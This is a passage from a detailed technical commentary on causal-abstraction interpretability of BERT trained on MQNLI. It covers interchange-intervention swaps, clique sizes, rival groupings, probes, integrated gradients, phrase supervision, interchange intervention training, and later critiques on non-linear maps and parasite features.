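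Scores for different nodes are not fully comparable. V has two possible values, so two examples often have the same value, and swapping it between them should then change nothing. Q_Subj has 16 possible signatures, so most swaps introduce a different one. A clique of a given size is therefore harder to obtain for Q_Subj than for V.

Even the lowest BERT score, 5.5%, represents a clique of 55 examples on which every swap succeeded. If BERT's answers after a swap were random, the largest clique would have about six examples. The researchers concluded that for almost all nodes, the algorithm describes BERT on a significant number of examples. The comparison with chance supports this conclusion, but it would be misleading to read it as a claim about coverage, since for most nodes the algorithm has not been shown to fit about nine tenths of the sample.

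### The two baselines

The BiLSTM's cliques had at most 25 examples for any node, even though it had learned its training data almost perfectly. Fitting MQNLI examples is therefore not enough for the swapping procedure to find large cliques in a network.

We can learn little more from the comparison. The BiLSTM's poor test score shows that it had not learned the general rule, so we would not expect to find the algorithm's intermediate results inside it. The researchers also had fewer places to look, because they tried BiLSTMs with two, four and six layers but searched 11 layers of BERT. A more demanding comparison would use a network that does as well as BERT on the test set but works differently.

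The June version of the paper also included a BERT without fine-tuning on MQNLI, as a baseline to distinguish the effects of learning the task from results that any network with this architecture would produce. This baseline can't show whether BERT could already compare noun phrases after pre-training, because the final layer, which turns the CLS vector into a label, has not been trained to predict MQNLI labels. Even if the network made a useful comparison internally, it would not lead to the right answer.

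### The relation between the object noun phrases

The best site for NP_Obj is in layer 4, above the adjective before the premise's object. In the premise "every baker happily eats some stale bread", the site is above "stale". If the premise has no such adjective, the site is above the empty token ε.

At the input, this column contains only the adjective and its position, which are not enough to determine the relation. "Stale bread" forward-entails "bread", is equivalent to "stale bread", and is independent of "idea", although the premise's adjective is the same each time. For the vector to play the role of NP_Obj, information about the noun next to the adjective and about the adjective and noun in the other sentence has to reach the column within four layers.

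The vector's effect on the answer must also no longer depend on the particular words, because within the clique of 383 examples, vectors from sentences with other words always gave the answer that the algorithm predicts.

BERT then has eight layers left to carry the result to the CLS column. When an impactful swap succeeds, BERT has used the inserted vector and has not recomputed the relation from the columns above the original nouns.

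The researchers interpret this to mean that BERT composes in two steps, first combining the four object words into a representation of their relation, then combining that representation with the rest of the input to produce the label. They limit the claim to the 383 examples, which is necessary because the clique gives no guarantee about the other 617.

### Rival groupings of words

A vector could match NP_Obj on many examples without representing exactly that relation. It might depend on only three of the four words, or also on a fifth. The researchers therefore tested 22 rival models. Like the submodel for NP_Obj, each has a single intermediate variable, but it depends on a slightly different group of words. The words outside the group go straight to the final step.

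These are the clique sizes for the ten rivals with fewer words, in percent:

| Object words removed from the group | Clique size |
|---|---|
| none (NP_Obj itself) | 38.3 |
| premise's noun | 33.8 |
| hypothesis's noun and premise's adjective | 32.2 |
| premise's noun and adjective | 32.1 |
| hypothesis's noun | 31.9 |
| hypothesis's noun and adjective | 31.9 |
| premise's noun and hypothesis's adjective | 31.6 |
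| premise's adjective | 15.8 |
| hypothesis's adjective | 15.7 |
| both nouns | 14.1 |
| both adjectives | 8.8 |

The other 12 rivals add one word to the four:

| Word added to the group | From the premise | From the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| subject adjective | 30.5 | 13.4 |
| subject noun | 37.2 | 12.0 |
| negation | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| adverb | 26.9 | 16.2 |
| verb | 35.6 | 13.4 |
| object quantifier | 16.2 | 12.0 |

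The published table labels both object quantifiers as coming from the hypothesis, but from the order of the entries, the one with 16.2 appears to be the premise's. The researchers did not try adding either subject quantifier.

NP_Obj has the highest score in both tables, which the paper presents as further support for it. But its margin over the closest rival, the one with the premise's subject noun, is only 1.1 points, or 11 examples out of 1,000. Such a small difference is weak evidence because the scores come from a single sample, the paper reports no error bars, and all the swaps used a single fine-tuned BERT. NP_Obj's score is also the maximum over dozens of sites on that same sample, so some of it may be luck. Rerunning the swaps at the chosen site with 1,000 fresh examples would have removed this last problem with little extra work.

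#### Why some wrong models score well

Many of the rivals that score above 30%, and so look competitive, predict almost nothing about composition. For example, one removes the hypothesis's object noun. After a swap, it compares the noun in the source's premise with the noun in the base's hypothesis. These nouns come from different examples, so they nearly always differ.

Whenever the object nouns differ, the correct label is neutral. For example, if one sentence is about eating bread and the other about eating ideas, then in a situation where no bread is an idea, each can be true or false regardless of the other. The rival therefore predicts "neutral" after nearly every swap, whatever relation the source contains.

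All six rivals that remove exactly one noun make this prediction, and they score between 31.6% and 33.8%. MQNLI has equal numbers of the three labels, so about a third of the sample should be neutral, and the match with these scores is probably not a coincidence. Intervening on a site with little influence on BERT leaves neutral answers neutral, as these rivals predict, so the neutral examples could make up most of the clique.

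Adding the premise's subject noun has a similar effect. The swapped model then compares a subject noun from the source with one from the base. These nouns almost always differ, and two sentences about unrelated subjects are also neutral, so the rival's score of 37.2% is weak evidence that BERT's vector contains the subject noun.

However, the same argument applies to the rival that adds the subject noun from the hypothesis, and it scored only 12.0%, even though the two rivals should agree about nearly every swap. The verbs show a similar gap, with 35.6% for the premise and 13.4% for the hypothesis. The researchers remark that all the rivals have smaller cliques than NP_Obj, but they do not discuss these gaps. Perhaps the search for cliques is unstable, or the rivals differed in some way that their description omits. Either way, a one-point lead over such a rival is inconclusive.

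#### The more informative rivals

The 383 examples for NP_Obj may also be mostly neutral. Counting the labels and relations in the clique would help determine this, since its size alone is not enough. If a third of the sample is neutral, at least about 50 of the 383 must be entailments or contradictions, so the clique cannot be purely neutral, though it could still be mostly neutral.

The rivals with low scores give better evidence. Removing both nouns leaves the pair of adjectives, which is the algorithm's node Adj_Obj, and its score of 14.1% matches the main results. Removing both adjectives leaves N_Obj, which scores 8.8%. These two models are therefore parts of the natural-logic tree, although the paper introduces the rivals as alternatives to it.

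NP_Obj scored more than twice as high as Adj_Obj, N_Obj, or either of the two rivals that remove a single adjective, both of which scored about 16%. The comparison with Adj_Obj and N_Obj suggests that a large clique requires much more than many examples whose label stays the same for every value of the node. Those two nodes can influence the label only through NP_Obj, so they have at least as many such examples as NP_Obj does.

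This pattern would be expected if the vector combines the nouns with the adjectives. A vector that follows the algorithm's rule for NP_Obj should not match the adjectives alone whenever the nouns differ, or the nouns alone whenever the adjectives differ.

The comparison with rival models shows that BERT's vector fits the combination of nouns and adjectives much better than it fits either pair alone. It provides much weaker evidence that the vector depends only on these four words.

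### What probes found

The researchers also trained probes to read the relations directly from BERT's vectors. Here is the form they used, for a vector h:

probabilities of the possible relations = softmax(A·h + b)

The matrix A and the vector b are learned, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The researchers limited A to a rank of 8 or 32, which restricts how much the probe can learn by itself. They trained a separate probe for each pairing of a node with a candidate site, using 12,800 examples from BERT's training set and another 2,000 to decide when to stop. As in the swapping experiments, they left out examples that BERT got wrong.

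Probes could decode the NP_Obj relation at nearly all sites, but swaps had the expected effect at only a few. For single nouns, verbs and modifiers, probe accuracy was close to 100% everywhere except above the CLS and separator tokens.

#### Correcting for memorization

A probe can achieve high accuracy by memorizing combinations of words, in which case BERT may not have computed their relation at all. To correct for this, the researchers used selectivity, a measure that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019:

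selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on a control task

In the control task, each combination of words has a randomly chosen label. For example, "stale bread" with "bread" might always be labeled cover, and "odd idea" with "idea" might always be labeled negation. The labels don't depend on the relations between the phrases, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing the words.

How useful this correction is depends on the node:

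- For single nouns, verbs and modifiers, selectivity was high only in the last few layers. The lower layers contain more information about which words the input has, and this helps a probe memorize the control labels.
- For phrases, the control probes did hardly better than guessing. NP_Obj alone has about 100 million possible combinations of words. Subtracting a nearly constant number does not change which sites look best, so selectivity gave the same picture as accuracy.
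- For quantifiers and negation, selectivity was close to zero, since a probe can easily memorize a handful of combinations. A low value here does not mean that the information is missing.

Selectivity therefore could not explain why probes succeeded at so many more sites than swaps did.

#### Information without influence

A better explanation is that many of these vectors contain the relation without affecting BERT's answer, like the idle hidden unit in the addition example. Geiger and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of probes.

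Probes can even support the wrong algorithm. Suppose a network receives the numbers x, y and z, and each of three small matrices computes one value:

first value = x + y
second value = x + y + z
third value = z

The network adds x, y and z in one step. Its output is the second value, and the other two have a weight of zero. But a probe on the first value would recover x + y perfectly, and a probe on the third would recover z, so together they would seem to confirm that the network first adds x and y and then adds z.

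The probe results still have some value. A probe of this kind only computes weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, which is a poor way to check whether two words are identical. Its success at so many sites suggests that BERT had already done much of the comparison and that the result had spread widely through the grid.

A failed swap also does not prove that BERT ignores the information at a site, since other columns may contain copies of it. The swaps identify places where one vector is enough to control the answer, but other places may also contribute to it.

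### What integrated gradients found

The last comparison used integrated gradients, a 2017 method that attributes a share of a network's output to each part of its input or hidden layers. The method moves the values gradually from a neutral starting point to their actual level and adds up how strongly the output responds.

The researchers applied it to pairs in which the premise and hypothesis differ in only one position, such as "every baker eats some stale bread" and "every baker eats some odd bread". The label is neutral, but it would be entailment if the adjectives were the same, so the adjectives should matter more than the words that match. For each pair, the researchers compared the differing position with a randomly chosen matching one. They used only the first layer because in later layers the importance shifts to CLS, which BERT uses to compute its answer.

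The positions with different words had significantly higher values (p < 0.00001 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired measurements). The average value at these positions was positive, as expected. One sentence in the appendix attributes this to the matching positions instead, but the plot's caption and the researchers' stated expectation indicate that this is a mistake.

The result is a reasonable but fairly undemanding check that BERT responds to the words that decide the label, since a network with many shortcuts could pass it. Unlike a probe, integrated gradients measures a vector's influence on the output, but only how much the vector matters for a given input. It therefore cannot distinguish a vector that represents "stale" from one that represents the relation between "stale bread" and "bread". The swaps can make that distinction because the algorithm predicts a specific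 answer for each replacement.

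## What BERT was taught: labelled phrases and structure added by training

The researchers located NP_Obj, the relation between the object noun phrases, in a BERT trained on MQNLI sentence pairs and, with each one, 11 pairs of shorter phrases or single words. Each of these 11 pairs had a label for the relation between its two members, and one of them was the pair of object noun phrases. Some of the structure that the researchers found with the swaps may therefore come from these labels rather than from learning to judge sentences.

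### Phrase supervision

The practice dates from 2019, when Geiger and colleagues trained each network on 12 predictions per example, one for the sentences and 11 for their parts. They illustrated it with this pair:

- Premise: every tall kid happily kicks every rock.
- Hypothesis: no tall kid does not kick some large rock.

The hypothesis means that every tall kid kicks some large rock, so the label is entailment. The 11 additional examples are:

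| Node | Part of the premise | Part of the hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adj_Subj | tall | tall | equivalence |
| N_Subj | kid | kid | equivalence |
| NP_Subj | tall kid | tall kid | equivalence |
| Adv | happily | ε | forward entailment |
| V | kicks | kicks | equivalence |
| VP | happily kicks | kicks | forward entailment |
| Adj_Obj | ε | large | reverse entailment |
| N_Obj | rock | rock | equivalence |
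| NP_Obj | rock | large rock | reverse entailment |
| QP_Obj | happily kicks every rock | kicks some large rock | forward entailment |
| NegP | happily kicks every rock | does not kick some large rock | alternation |

All 14 of the algorithm's intermediate nodes get examples except the two quantifier nodes and the negation node, which get none because they do not simplify their input.

For BERT, the researchers created each phrase example in four steps, which an appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* describes:

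1. Take the words below one node of the composition tree, from both sentences. For NP_Obj in the example above, these are "ε rock" and "large rock".
2. Compute their relation with the natural-logic algorithm and use it as the label. The phrase labels are separate from the three sentence labels, so "forward entailment" between phrases and "entailment" between sentences are different outputs.
3. Keep the words in the positions they have in the full sentences. Fill all other positions with padding, and mask them so that BERT's attention cannot draw on them.
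4. Put the phrase example in the same training batch as the sentences it came from.

A batch contained 16 sentence pairs and 176 phrase pairs. The 500,000 sentence pairs in the training set yielded 5.5 million phrase pairs, so most of BERT's fine-tuning examples were phrase pairs.

### What happens without the labels

The researchers also trained BERT on the sentences alone, with the same search over training settings. Test accuracy fell from 88.50% to 54.51%, and development set accuracy from 88.25% to 55.42%. A rule that only counts negative expressions would score higher, at 66.7%.

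Pre-training mattered about as much as the phrase examples, and neither was enough by itself. A BERT that started from random parameters reached only about 49.1%, presumably with the phrase examples, since the paper mentions no other change.

In the 2019 experiments, every network failed on the hardest split without phrase labels, including the two whose architecture follows the composition tree. With the labels, those two did well, but the four standard networks still failed. Of the four, only CBoW improved significantly, and Geiger and colleagues suspected that it had learned only the relations between single words. The hardest split seems to require phrase labels, but they do not lead every network to combine relations correctly.

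### Was the structure taught?

BERT learned from millions of labelled examples which relation holds between phrases such as "rock" and "large rock". A critic could say that the swaps at NP_Obj merely recovered what the researchers had put in. If so, the swaps would be evidence that BERT can learn these relations from labels, but not that it learns them just from being trained to compare sentences.

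One reply to the critic is that the hardest split is fair only with these labels, since fairness requires the correct value at every node. This is a good reason to include them, and it makes the drop to 54.51% unsurprising, but it doesn't explain where the structure came from.

Another reply is that the BiLSTM received the same phrase labels, yet its largest clique for any node was only 2.5% of the sample. Training on the labels is therefore not sufficient to produce a network that matches the algorithm. A weakness of this comparison is that the two networks received the phrases in different forms. BERT received "large rock" in its usual position near the end of the hypothesis. For the BiLSTM, the researchers moved the phrases to the start of the input, with a separator between them, which may have made it harder for the network to apply what it learned about phrases to full sentences.

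Each labelled phrase pair is a separate input, and its label applies only to BERT's final output. No label specifies what the vector above "stale" in layer 4 should contain when BERT processes a whole sentence. The tree-structured networks of 2019 had much more direct guidance, because they predicted each relation from the internal vector at the matching node of their tree.

The swaps at NP_Obj are evidence that BERT did not learn completely separate skills for phrases and sentences, at least for the 383 examples in the clique, since the vector there affects the label of the whole sentence pair. The training setup also encourages BERT to reuse what it learns from phrases, because the same parameters process phrases and sentences, and the words keep their positions. If the early layers learn to compare "rock" with "large rock" when everything else is masked, they may well do the same when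 the other words are present.

The scores for different nodes suggest that phrase labels are only part of the explanation. NP_Subj and NP_Obj received the same number of labelled examples, but their clique sizes were 6.7% and 38.3%, so extra labels do not explain NP_Obj's higher score. Neg and Q_Subj had the second- and fourth-highest scores without any labels of their own, but this is weaker evidence because each node compares only a single pair of words.

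The paper does not report swaps on the BERT trained without phrase examples, which would have tested the objection more directly. A negative result would still have been ambiguous, because that network had not learned the task. A better test would use a BERT that solves the task without phrase labels, and a later study produced such models.

### Training with swaps

In 2022, Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which uses the swap as a training signal instead of a test. They first choose a node of the algorithm and a site in the network, then train the network until swaps at the site have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

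Potts (2022), in *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks*, illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers and is supposed to store the sum of the first two at a certain site. The base input is (1, 3, 5), which sums to 9, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), which sums to 15. After the swap, the network should output 4 + 5 + 5 = 14. If it outputs anything else, training adjusts its parameters to bring the output closer to 14.

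For BERT, let g(R(s), w(b)) again be the algorithm's answer after a swap from source s into base b, and let p(b, L ← v(s)) be BERT's output scores after the matching swap at site L. The IIT loss is

IIT loss = Σ Loss(g(R(s), w(b)), p(b, L ← v(s)))

where the sum runs over pairs of base and source. Loss is an ordinary measure of prediction error, such as cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. IIA counts how many of the same predictions are right. Training needs the graded version, because a count doesn't indicate in which direction to change the parameters.

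Each training step traces the error backward from the output. The error passes through the swapped vector into the run on the source, where the vector came from, and through the other columns into the run on the base. Training thus adjusts the layers below the site to produce a vector that works in other sentences, and the layers above to use it.

If the loss is zero for every pair, all swaps succeed, and the algorithm with that one node is a constructive abstraction of the network. All swaps can also succeed while the loss is still above zero, as happened with the small "x and y" network described earlier after one step of this training.

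### The MQNLI experiment

The chosen node was QP_Obj, the relation between the two predicates before negation. In the notebook on MQNLI, Zur shows what resetting this node does in the algorithm:

- Premise: every dog climbed some tree.
- Hypothesis: some dog not climbed some tree.

The hypothesis means that some dog climbed no tree, so it contradicts the premise. QP_Obj is equivalence because both predicates are "climbed some tree". Setting it to negation changes the answer to entailment. A source with the negation relation could be "every child threw some rock" and "every child threw no rock", since throwing some rock and throwing no rock are exact opposites.

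In IIT, the researchers would take BERT's vector for such a source, insert it into the run on the sentences about dogs, and train BERT to answer "entailment". They placed the site above the premise's verb and tried layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The data came from the same hardest split as before, but without phrase examples.

They drew 50,000 bases from the training set and paired each with 20 sources, which gave a million pairs. They tried to make half of these pairs impactful. Ordinary training on the sentence labels continued at the same time, with equal weight.

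When the site was in layer 6 or higher, both test accuracy and IIA were close to 100%. Because half of the swaps were impactful, a site with no influence on the answer would have an IIA of only about 50%. Lower layers suit QP_Obj less well, probably because the relation depends on ten words and the information from all of them has to reach the column above the verb first.

This BERT clearly has the structure at the chosen site, but because its training required it. The result shows that a network of this size can keep the relation between two long phrases in a single vector and use it correctly, but it is not evidence that the BERT of 2021 did so.

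### The same answers without the same structure

For comparison, the researchers also trained BERT with data augmentation. Instead of exchanging vectors, they exchanged words. They replaced the predicates of one example with those of another and trained BERT on the result as an ordinary input. With the dogs as the base and the children as the source, the new pair is:

- Premise: every dog threw some rock.
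- Hypothesis: some dog not threw no rock.

The double negation in the hypothesis cancels out, so the label is entailment, which is also the answer IIT requires after the swap. The two match in general because, in the algorithm, the predicates affect the label only through QP_Obj. Both methods therefore teach the same correct answers, but IIT supplies the new information as a vector at the chosen site, while the other method supplies it as words in the input.

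BERT trained with augmentation also had excellent accuracy, but its IIA at the chosen site was very low, meaning that exchanging its vector above the verb did not have the effect of exchanging QP_Obj. A network can therefore solve MQNLI without keeping this relation at that site.

The high scores from both methods show what BERT can learn with help beyond the original sentences, so they should not count as ordinary generalization from the hardest split. Exchanging predicates can bring back combinations of phrases that the split keeps out of training. IIT creates no new sentences, but it uses the algorithm's answers for combinations that the training set leaves out.

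#### The role of the architecture

Augmentation had a different effect on the image task in which one handwritten digit points to another. Without any training on swaps, it raised test accuracy from 0% to 90.90% and test IIA from 20.60% to 92.00%. IIT did slightly better, with 93.93% accuracy and 94.85% IIA.

The network in that experiment processes images by convolution, which combines neighboring points, so information about a digit tends to stay in its own corner of the grid. The researchers chose their sites with this in mind, and they believe this locality explains why even ordinary training gave a fairly high IIA on the training data. In BERT, attention can move information about the predicates to any column, so there is no comparable reason to expect that information in the column above the verb.

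In a test of direct labelling on the image task, the researchers trained a small classifier to read each digit from its chosen site, using the errors to update both the classifier and the network. This specifies the content of a site more directly than phrase supervision does, but test accuracy stayed at 0% and IIA at 20.50%, so labels can make information easy to read from a vector without making the network use it properly.

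#### What the fixed site leaves open

The low IIA after augmentation applies only to the sites above the premise's verb. The researchers chose this column before training, which is reasonable for IIT because training can move the relation there. A network trained in another way may store QP_Obj above a quantifier, above CLS, or across several columns. Finding out would require a search of the network like the one in 2021.

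That earlier search could not have found QP_Obj above the verb either, because for this node it covered only the columns above the two object quantifiers, CLS and the separators. The two studies examined different columns of differently trained networks, and together they do not establish whether BERT computes QP_Obj without being forced to.

The BERT trained with augmentation would also be good for testing the objection about phrase labels, because it solved the task with only the three sentence labels. Exchanging whole predicates may have taught it something about where a predicate begins and ends, but nothing specific about the object noun phrases inside. If swaps located NP_Obj in this network, the relation could not have come from phrase supervision. The published experiments on this network tested only QP_Obj.

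## Whether a successful swap identifies the algorithm a network runs

If every swap at a site succeeded, for every base and source, the single-node submodel would be a constructive abstraction of BERT, by the appendix proof in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. To conclude that BERT runs this part of the algorithm, we must also assume that a network that worked differently would have failed some of the swaps. Later work has tested this assumption. Whether it holds depends on what the researchers swap and how freely they can choose it.

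### What else a whole vector carries

The 2021 swaps moved all the information in the vector at a site, so a swap can fail even if the hypothesis is right, or succeed under more than one hypothesis.

Swapping a whole vector can't distinguish a network that has computed a relation at that site from one that has only gathered the words needed to compute it. By layer 4, one network could have compared the object noun phrases and kept only the result. Another could have collected the two adjectives and two nouns in one column, and compare them in a later layer. After a swap, both networks combine the source's object phrases with the base's other 14 words, so both give the answer that the algorithm predicts for every base and source.

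The rival models of 2021 don't settle this either, because they vary which words belong to the group and not what the network has done with them. The probes are more useful here. Suppose the vector simply adds up separate encodings of the premise's noun x and the hypothesis's noun y. A linear probe's score for "same noun" then has the form s(x) + t(y), and

[s(bread) + t(bread)] + [s(idea) + t(idea)] = [s(bread) + t(idea)] + [s(idea) + t(bread)]

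The two matching pairs have the same total score as the two mismatched pairs, so the probe can't score both matching pairs above both mismatched ones. The probes' success for NP_Obj is therefore evidence against the second kind of network.

Swaps also create states that no input produces, because the inserted vector comes from one example and the other vectors in its layer come from another. One column may reflect "idea" while its neighbors reflect "bread". This is a particular problem in MQNLI, where different object nouns always make a pair neutral. If the mismatch between columns pushes BERT toward "neutral", the swap will seem to succeed whenever the algorithm also predicts "neutral".

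Swaps that should change the answer from neutral to something else are therefore better evidence. For example, "no baker eats some stale bread" is neutral to "no baker eats some bread". A source with reverse entailment between its object phrases should change the answer to entailment, whereas a mismatch between nouns would not.

### Swapping learned directions

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which exchanges only part of a vector and learns which part. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues describe the exchange in three steps: translate the vector into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates, and translate the result back. With a single direction v of length 1, the new vector is

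h′ = h_b + (v · (h_s − h_b)) v

where h_b and h_s are the vectors at the site for the base and the source. The result matches the source along v and the base in all directions perpendicular to v.

Researchers find the directions by training a rotation of the coordinates while keeping the network's parameters fixed. The algorithm's output is the correct answer for each swap, and training adjusts the rotation so that the network gives that answer as often as possible.

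This method can swap a relation without changing the verb in the same vector, and it can find information spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small network trained to judge whether the objects match within both of two pairs or within neither. Whether the network first checks each pair separately can't be read from its weights, but the search found a rotation under which an algorithm that does so is a constructive abstraction of the network.

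The risk comes from the search's greater freedom. The 2021 search for NP_Obj chose among about 70 sites, whereas a single direction in a vector of 768 numbers has 767 free parameters. Training sets these parameters using the answers the hypothesis predicts. The vector at the site is also a mixture of two vectors after the swap, so it may be unlike any the network normally produces.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

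A rotation is a linear map, but causal abstraction does not require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
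- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible answer.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each node of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The interventions in this theorem are swaps, as in the study of BERT, and may involve several nodes at once.

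The proof constructs the map using new coordinates, each of which identifies the whole input. Such coordinates exist because the inputs are countable and remain distinct. A swap replaces the coordinate assigned to a node, while the spare coordinates still identify the base. The new coordinate and the spare ones together determine what the algorithm would answer. If no ordinary input produces this combination, the map can send it to any unused state, and is defined to send it to one from which the network gives the required answer.

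In the earlier task of adding three digits, the source (4, 5, 9) separated x + y from y + z because the two hypotheses predict outputs of 12 and 15, respectively, after the swap. With unrestricted maps, this source no longer separates them, because one map can send the swapped state to a state that outputs 12 and another can send it to one that outputs 15. Each hypothesis then passes all its swaps on the same network, because the map performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

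#### Networks that cannot do the task

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, because swapping an example with itself leaves the network's state unchanged whatever map is used. But most swaps combine different examples, so a network that fails the task may still reach a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Sutter and colleagues tested this with trained non-linear maps.

On the task of comparing two pairs, linear maps fitted the algorithm much less well in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. Non-linear maps achieved nearly perfect IIA in every layer. The most complex maps reached more than 80% IIA even on networks with random parameters.

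The second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate value, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only those with 160 million or more learned the task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. IIA reached 100% with random parameters.

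The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The largest non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA both before and after that point, so its score did not show when the model learned the task. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues think this intuitively favors linear maps, but say they cannot justify the preference formally.

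In the experiments, IIA was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training. In the first task, IIA for an algorithm that copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear map. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs.

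### How far the theorem applies to the BERT study

The 2021 study used no learned map. Sutter and colleagues classify it as relying on the privileged bases hypothesis, according to which a network stores different pieces of information in separate sets of neurons. This is accurate for the columns of BERT, because a node could match only if a single site was enough to control its effect. Within a site, however, the study made no assumption about how the 768 numbers encode a relation. If φ is any invertible map on the vector at that site, exchanging the whole vector in the new coordinates gives

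φ⁻¹(φ(h_s)) = h_s

This is the same vector as without the map. The theorem's construction needs a map that mixes the swapped part of a layer with a part that stays in place.

So the theorem does not make the 2021 result trivial. It would apply if someone used an unrestricted map on whole layers of the same BERT. On the examples that BERT labels correctly, such a map could probably align it with the original tree, the regrouped tree that merges negation with the object quantifier, or an algorithm nobody would find plausible, so a perfect score would not help to choose between them.

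In the 2021 study, the researchers chose the best of several dozen sites, which can favor a lucky score but can't construct the required answers. They also looked for the largest clique after seeing which swaps had succeeded. Chance doesn't explain the large clique for NP_Obj, but they gave no rule for deciding in advance whether a new example belongs to it. Sutter and colleagues argue that generalization to unseen inputs should be central to this kind of analysis. For a clique, that would mean finding such a rule and testing it on new examples.

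### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) begin with a language model that chooses "is" after "key" and "are" after "keys". They add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. This neuron has no outgoing connections, so the new network behaves exactly like the old one. The subject's gender has no influence on the verb.

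They then consider a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. Suppose the neuron's value is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the verb is plural whenever the number coordinate is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so both have a number coordinate below 0, say −0.5.

| State | Gender neuron | Number coordinate | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| base, "man" | −1 | −0.5 | singular |
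| source, "woman" | +1 | −0.5 | singular |
| base after a swap along the halfway direction | 0 | +0.5 | plural |
| base after a swap of the whole vector | +1 | −0.5 | singular |

The third row follows from the formula for a single direction. The source differs from the base by (2, 0), and projecting this difference onto the halfway direction gives (1, 1). The swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in number, as if the network followed the rule "singular verbs for men, plural verbs for women". Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature, a swap that links a direction distinguishing the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output.

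#### When a linear map can create one

For a general invertible linear map, the swap has the form

h′ = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w

where r is the direction in which the swap reads the difference between the two examples, and w is the direction in which it changes the base. The only restriction is r · w = 1. The map can therefore read gender in one direction and write number in another, with as much amplification as it needs.

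The paper proves that such a map exists if three conditions hold. One direction must clearly separate the two classes of input, another must control the output, and the variation within each class must be small enough that swaps between similar inputs do not change the answer. The proof also requires the network's answers to match the algorithm's before any swap, but the paper does not list this as an assumption.

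A rotation uses the same direction for r and w, so it cannot amplify the difference. A second theorem shows that rotations can still produce parasite features, but only if the classes are further apart.

#### The experiments

The experiments used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates the whole vector, then applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. The swap exchanges one of those two coordinates.

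For the rule linking gender to number, the researchers trained the map on 400 sentence pairs with Pythia-1b and tested it on 50 others. The map had strong effects across layers, larger than those of a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swaps using the map multiplied the odds of the required verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well as the more flexible map. The researchers leave open whether the rotations in that model had also found parasite features.

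That rule is not a serious account of a language model, so the second experiment tested a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with a "carry the one" variable. For example, the base might be 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source 18 + 11 = 29, which does not. If the swap removes the carry, the answer for the base should become 81. Rotations could not align the model with this variable, but the more flexible map could.

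The researchers give two reasons to think that this map had not found the model's own carry variable:

- They removed the two dimensions that the map had found, and the model still solved 98.8% of the additions, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.12% on average, so the dimensions that the map had found mattered slightly more than random ones, but far less than a necessary carry variable should. As the paper notes, other parts of a network can compensate for a removed component, so the result is not conclusive.
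- They trained the same kind of map to change the answer by some other number n from 1 to 9 whenever the carry changed. It succeeded in at least 96.6% of cases for every n. The model cannot plausibly have a mechanism that adds 7 because of a carry, so success with 10 is weak evidence for a mechanism that adds 10.

Another check is to plot where ordinary inputs lie in the two dimensions. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the parasite features, the two classes lie side by side in a region where moving a prompt hardly changes its output, and the direction that changes the output is perpendicular to the one that separates the classes.

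Even so, researchers disagree about what makes such a feature false. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in which the separating direction does not affect the output and the steering direction is inactive on normal inputs. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation may also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. Sutter and colleagues object instead that the network does not connect the two directions, even though both may be active in normal use. Deciding whether it connects them requires evidence from outside the swap, such as the removal test. The model may also represent a carry variable non-linearly, which these experiments would miss.

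#### Whole vectors again

*Parasite Features* studies only learned maps, but the last row of the gender and number table suggests what its findings mean for BERT. Swapping the whole vector brings over the source's number along with its gender. Since "woman" is singular, the verb stays singular, and the false hypothesis fails. The 2021 swaps exchanged whole vectors, with no separate reading and writing directions for training to connect, so they could not have created a parasite feature in this way.

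The 2021 study also required BERT to label every example correctly before any swap. Language models do not use plural verbs for singular women, so the gender rule would have failed even when an example was swapped with itself. Swaps of whole vectors are still ambiguous in the way described earlier. A successful swap shows that the vector carries enough information to control the answer, but not what form that information takes.

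### What an abstraction claims

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues say that an algorithm is an abstraction of a network when it correctly predicts the effects of a particular set of interventions under a particular alignment. This is a more limited claim than saying the network runs the algorithm.

On this view, the network that only collects the four object words is not a counterexample. A model can describe it with a variable that has a separate value for each combination of words. The theory's value merge operation combines values that have the same effects, and merging all combinations with the same relation produces the submodel for NP_Obj. Both models correctly describe the network, at different levels of detail, but the simpler one does not show that the network has already discarded the words.

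#### Degrees of approximation

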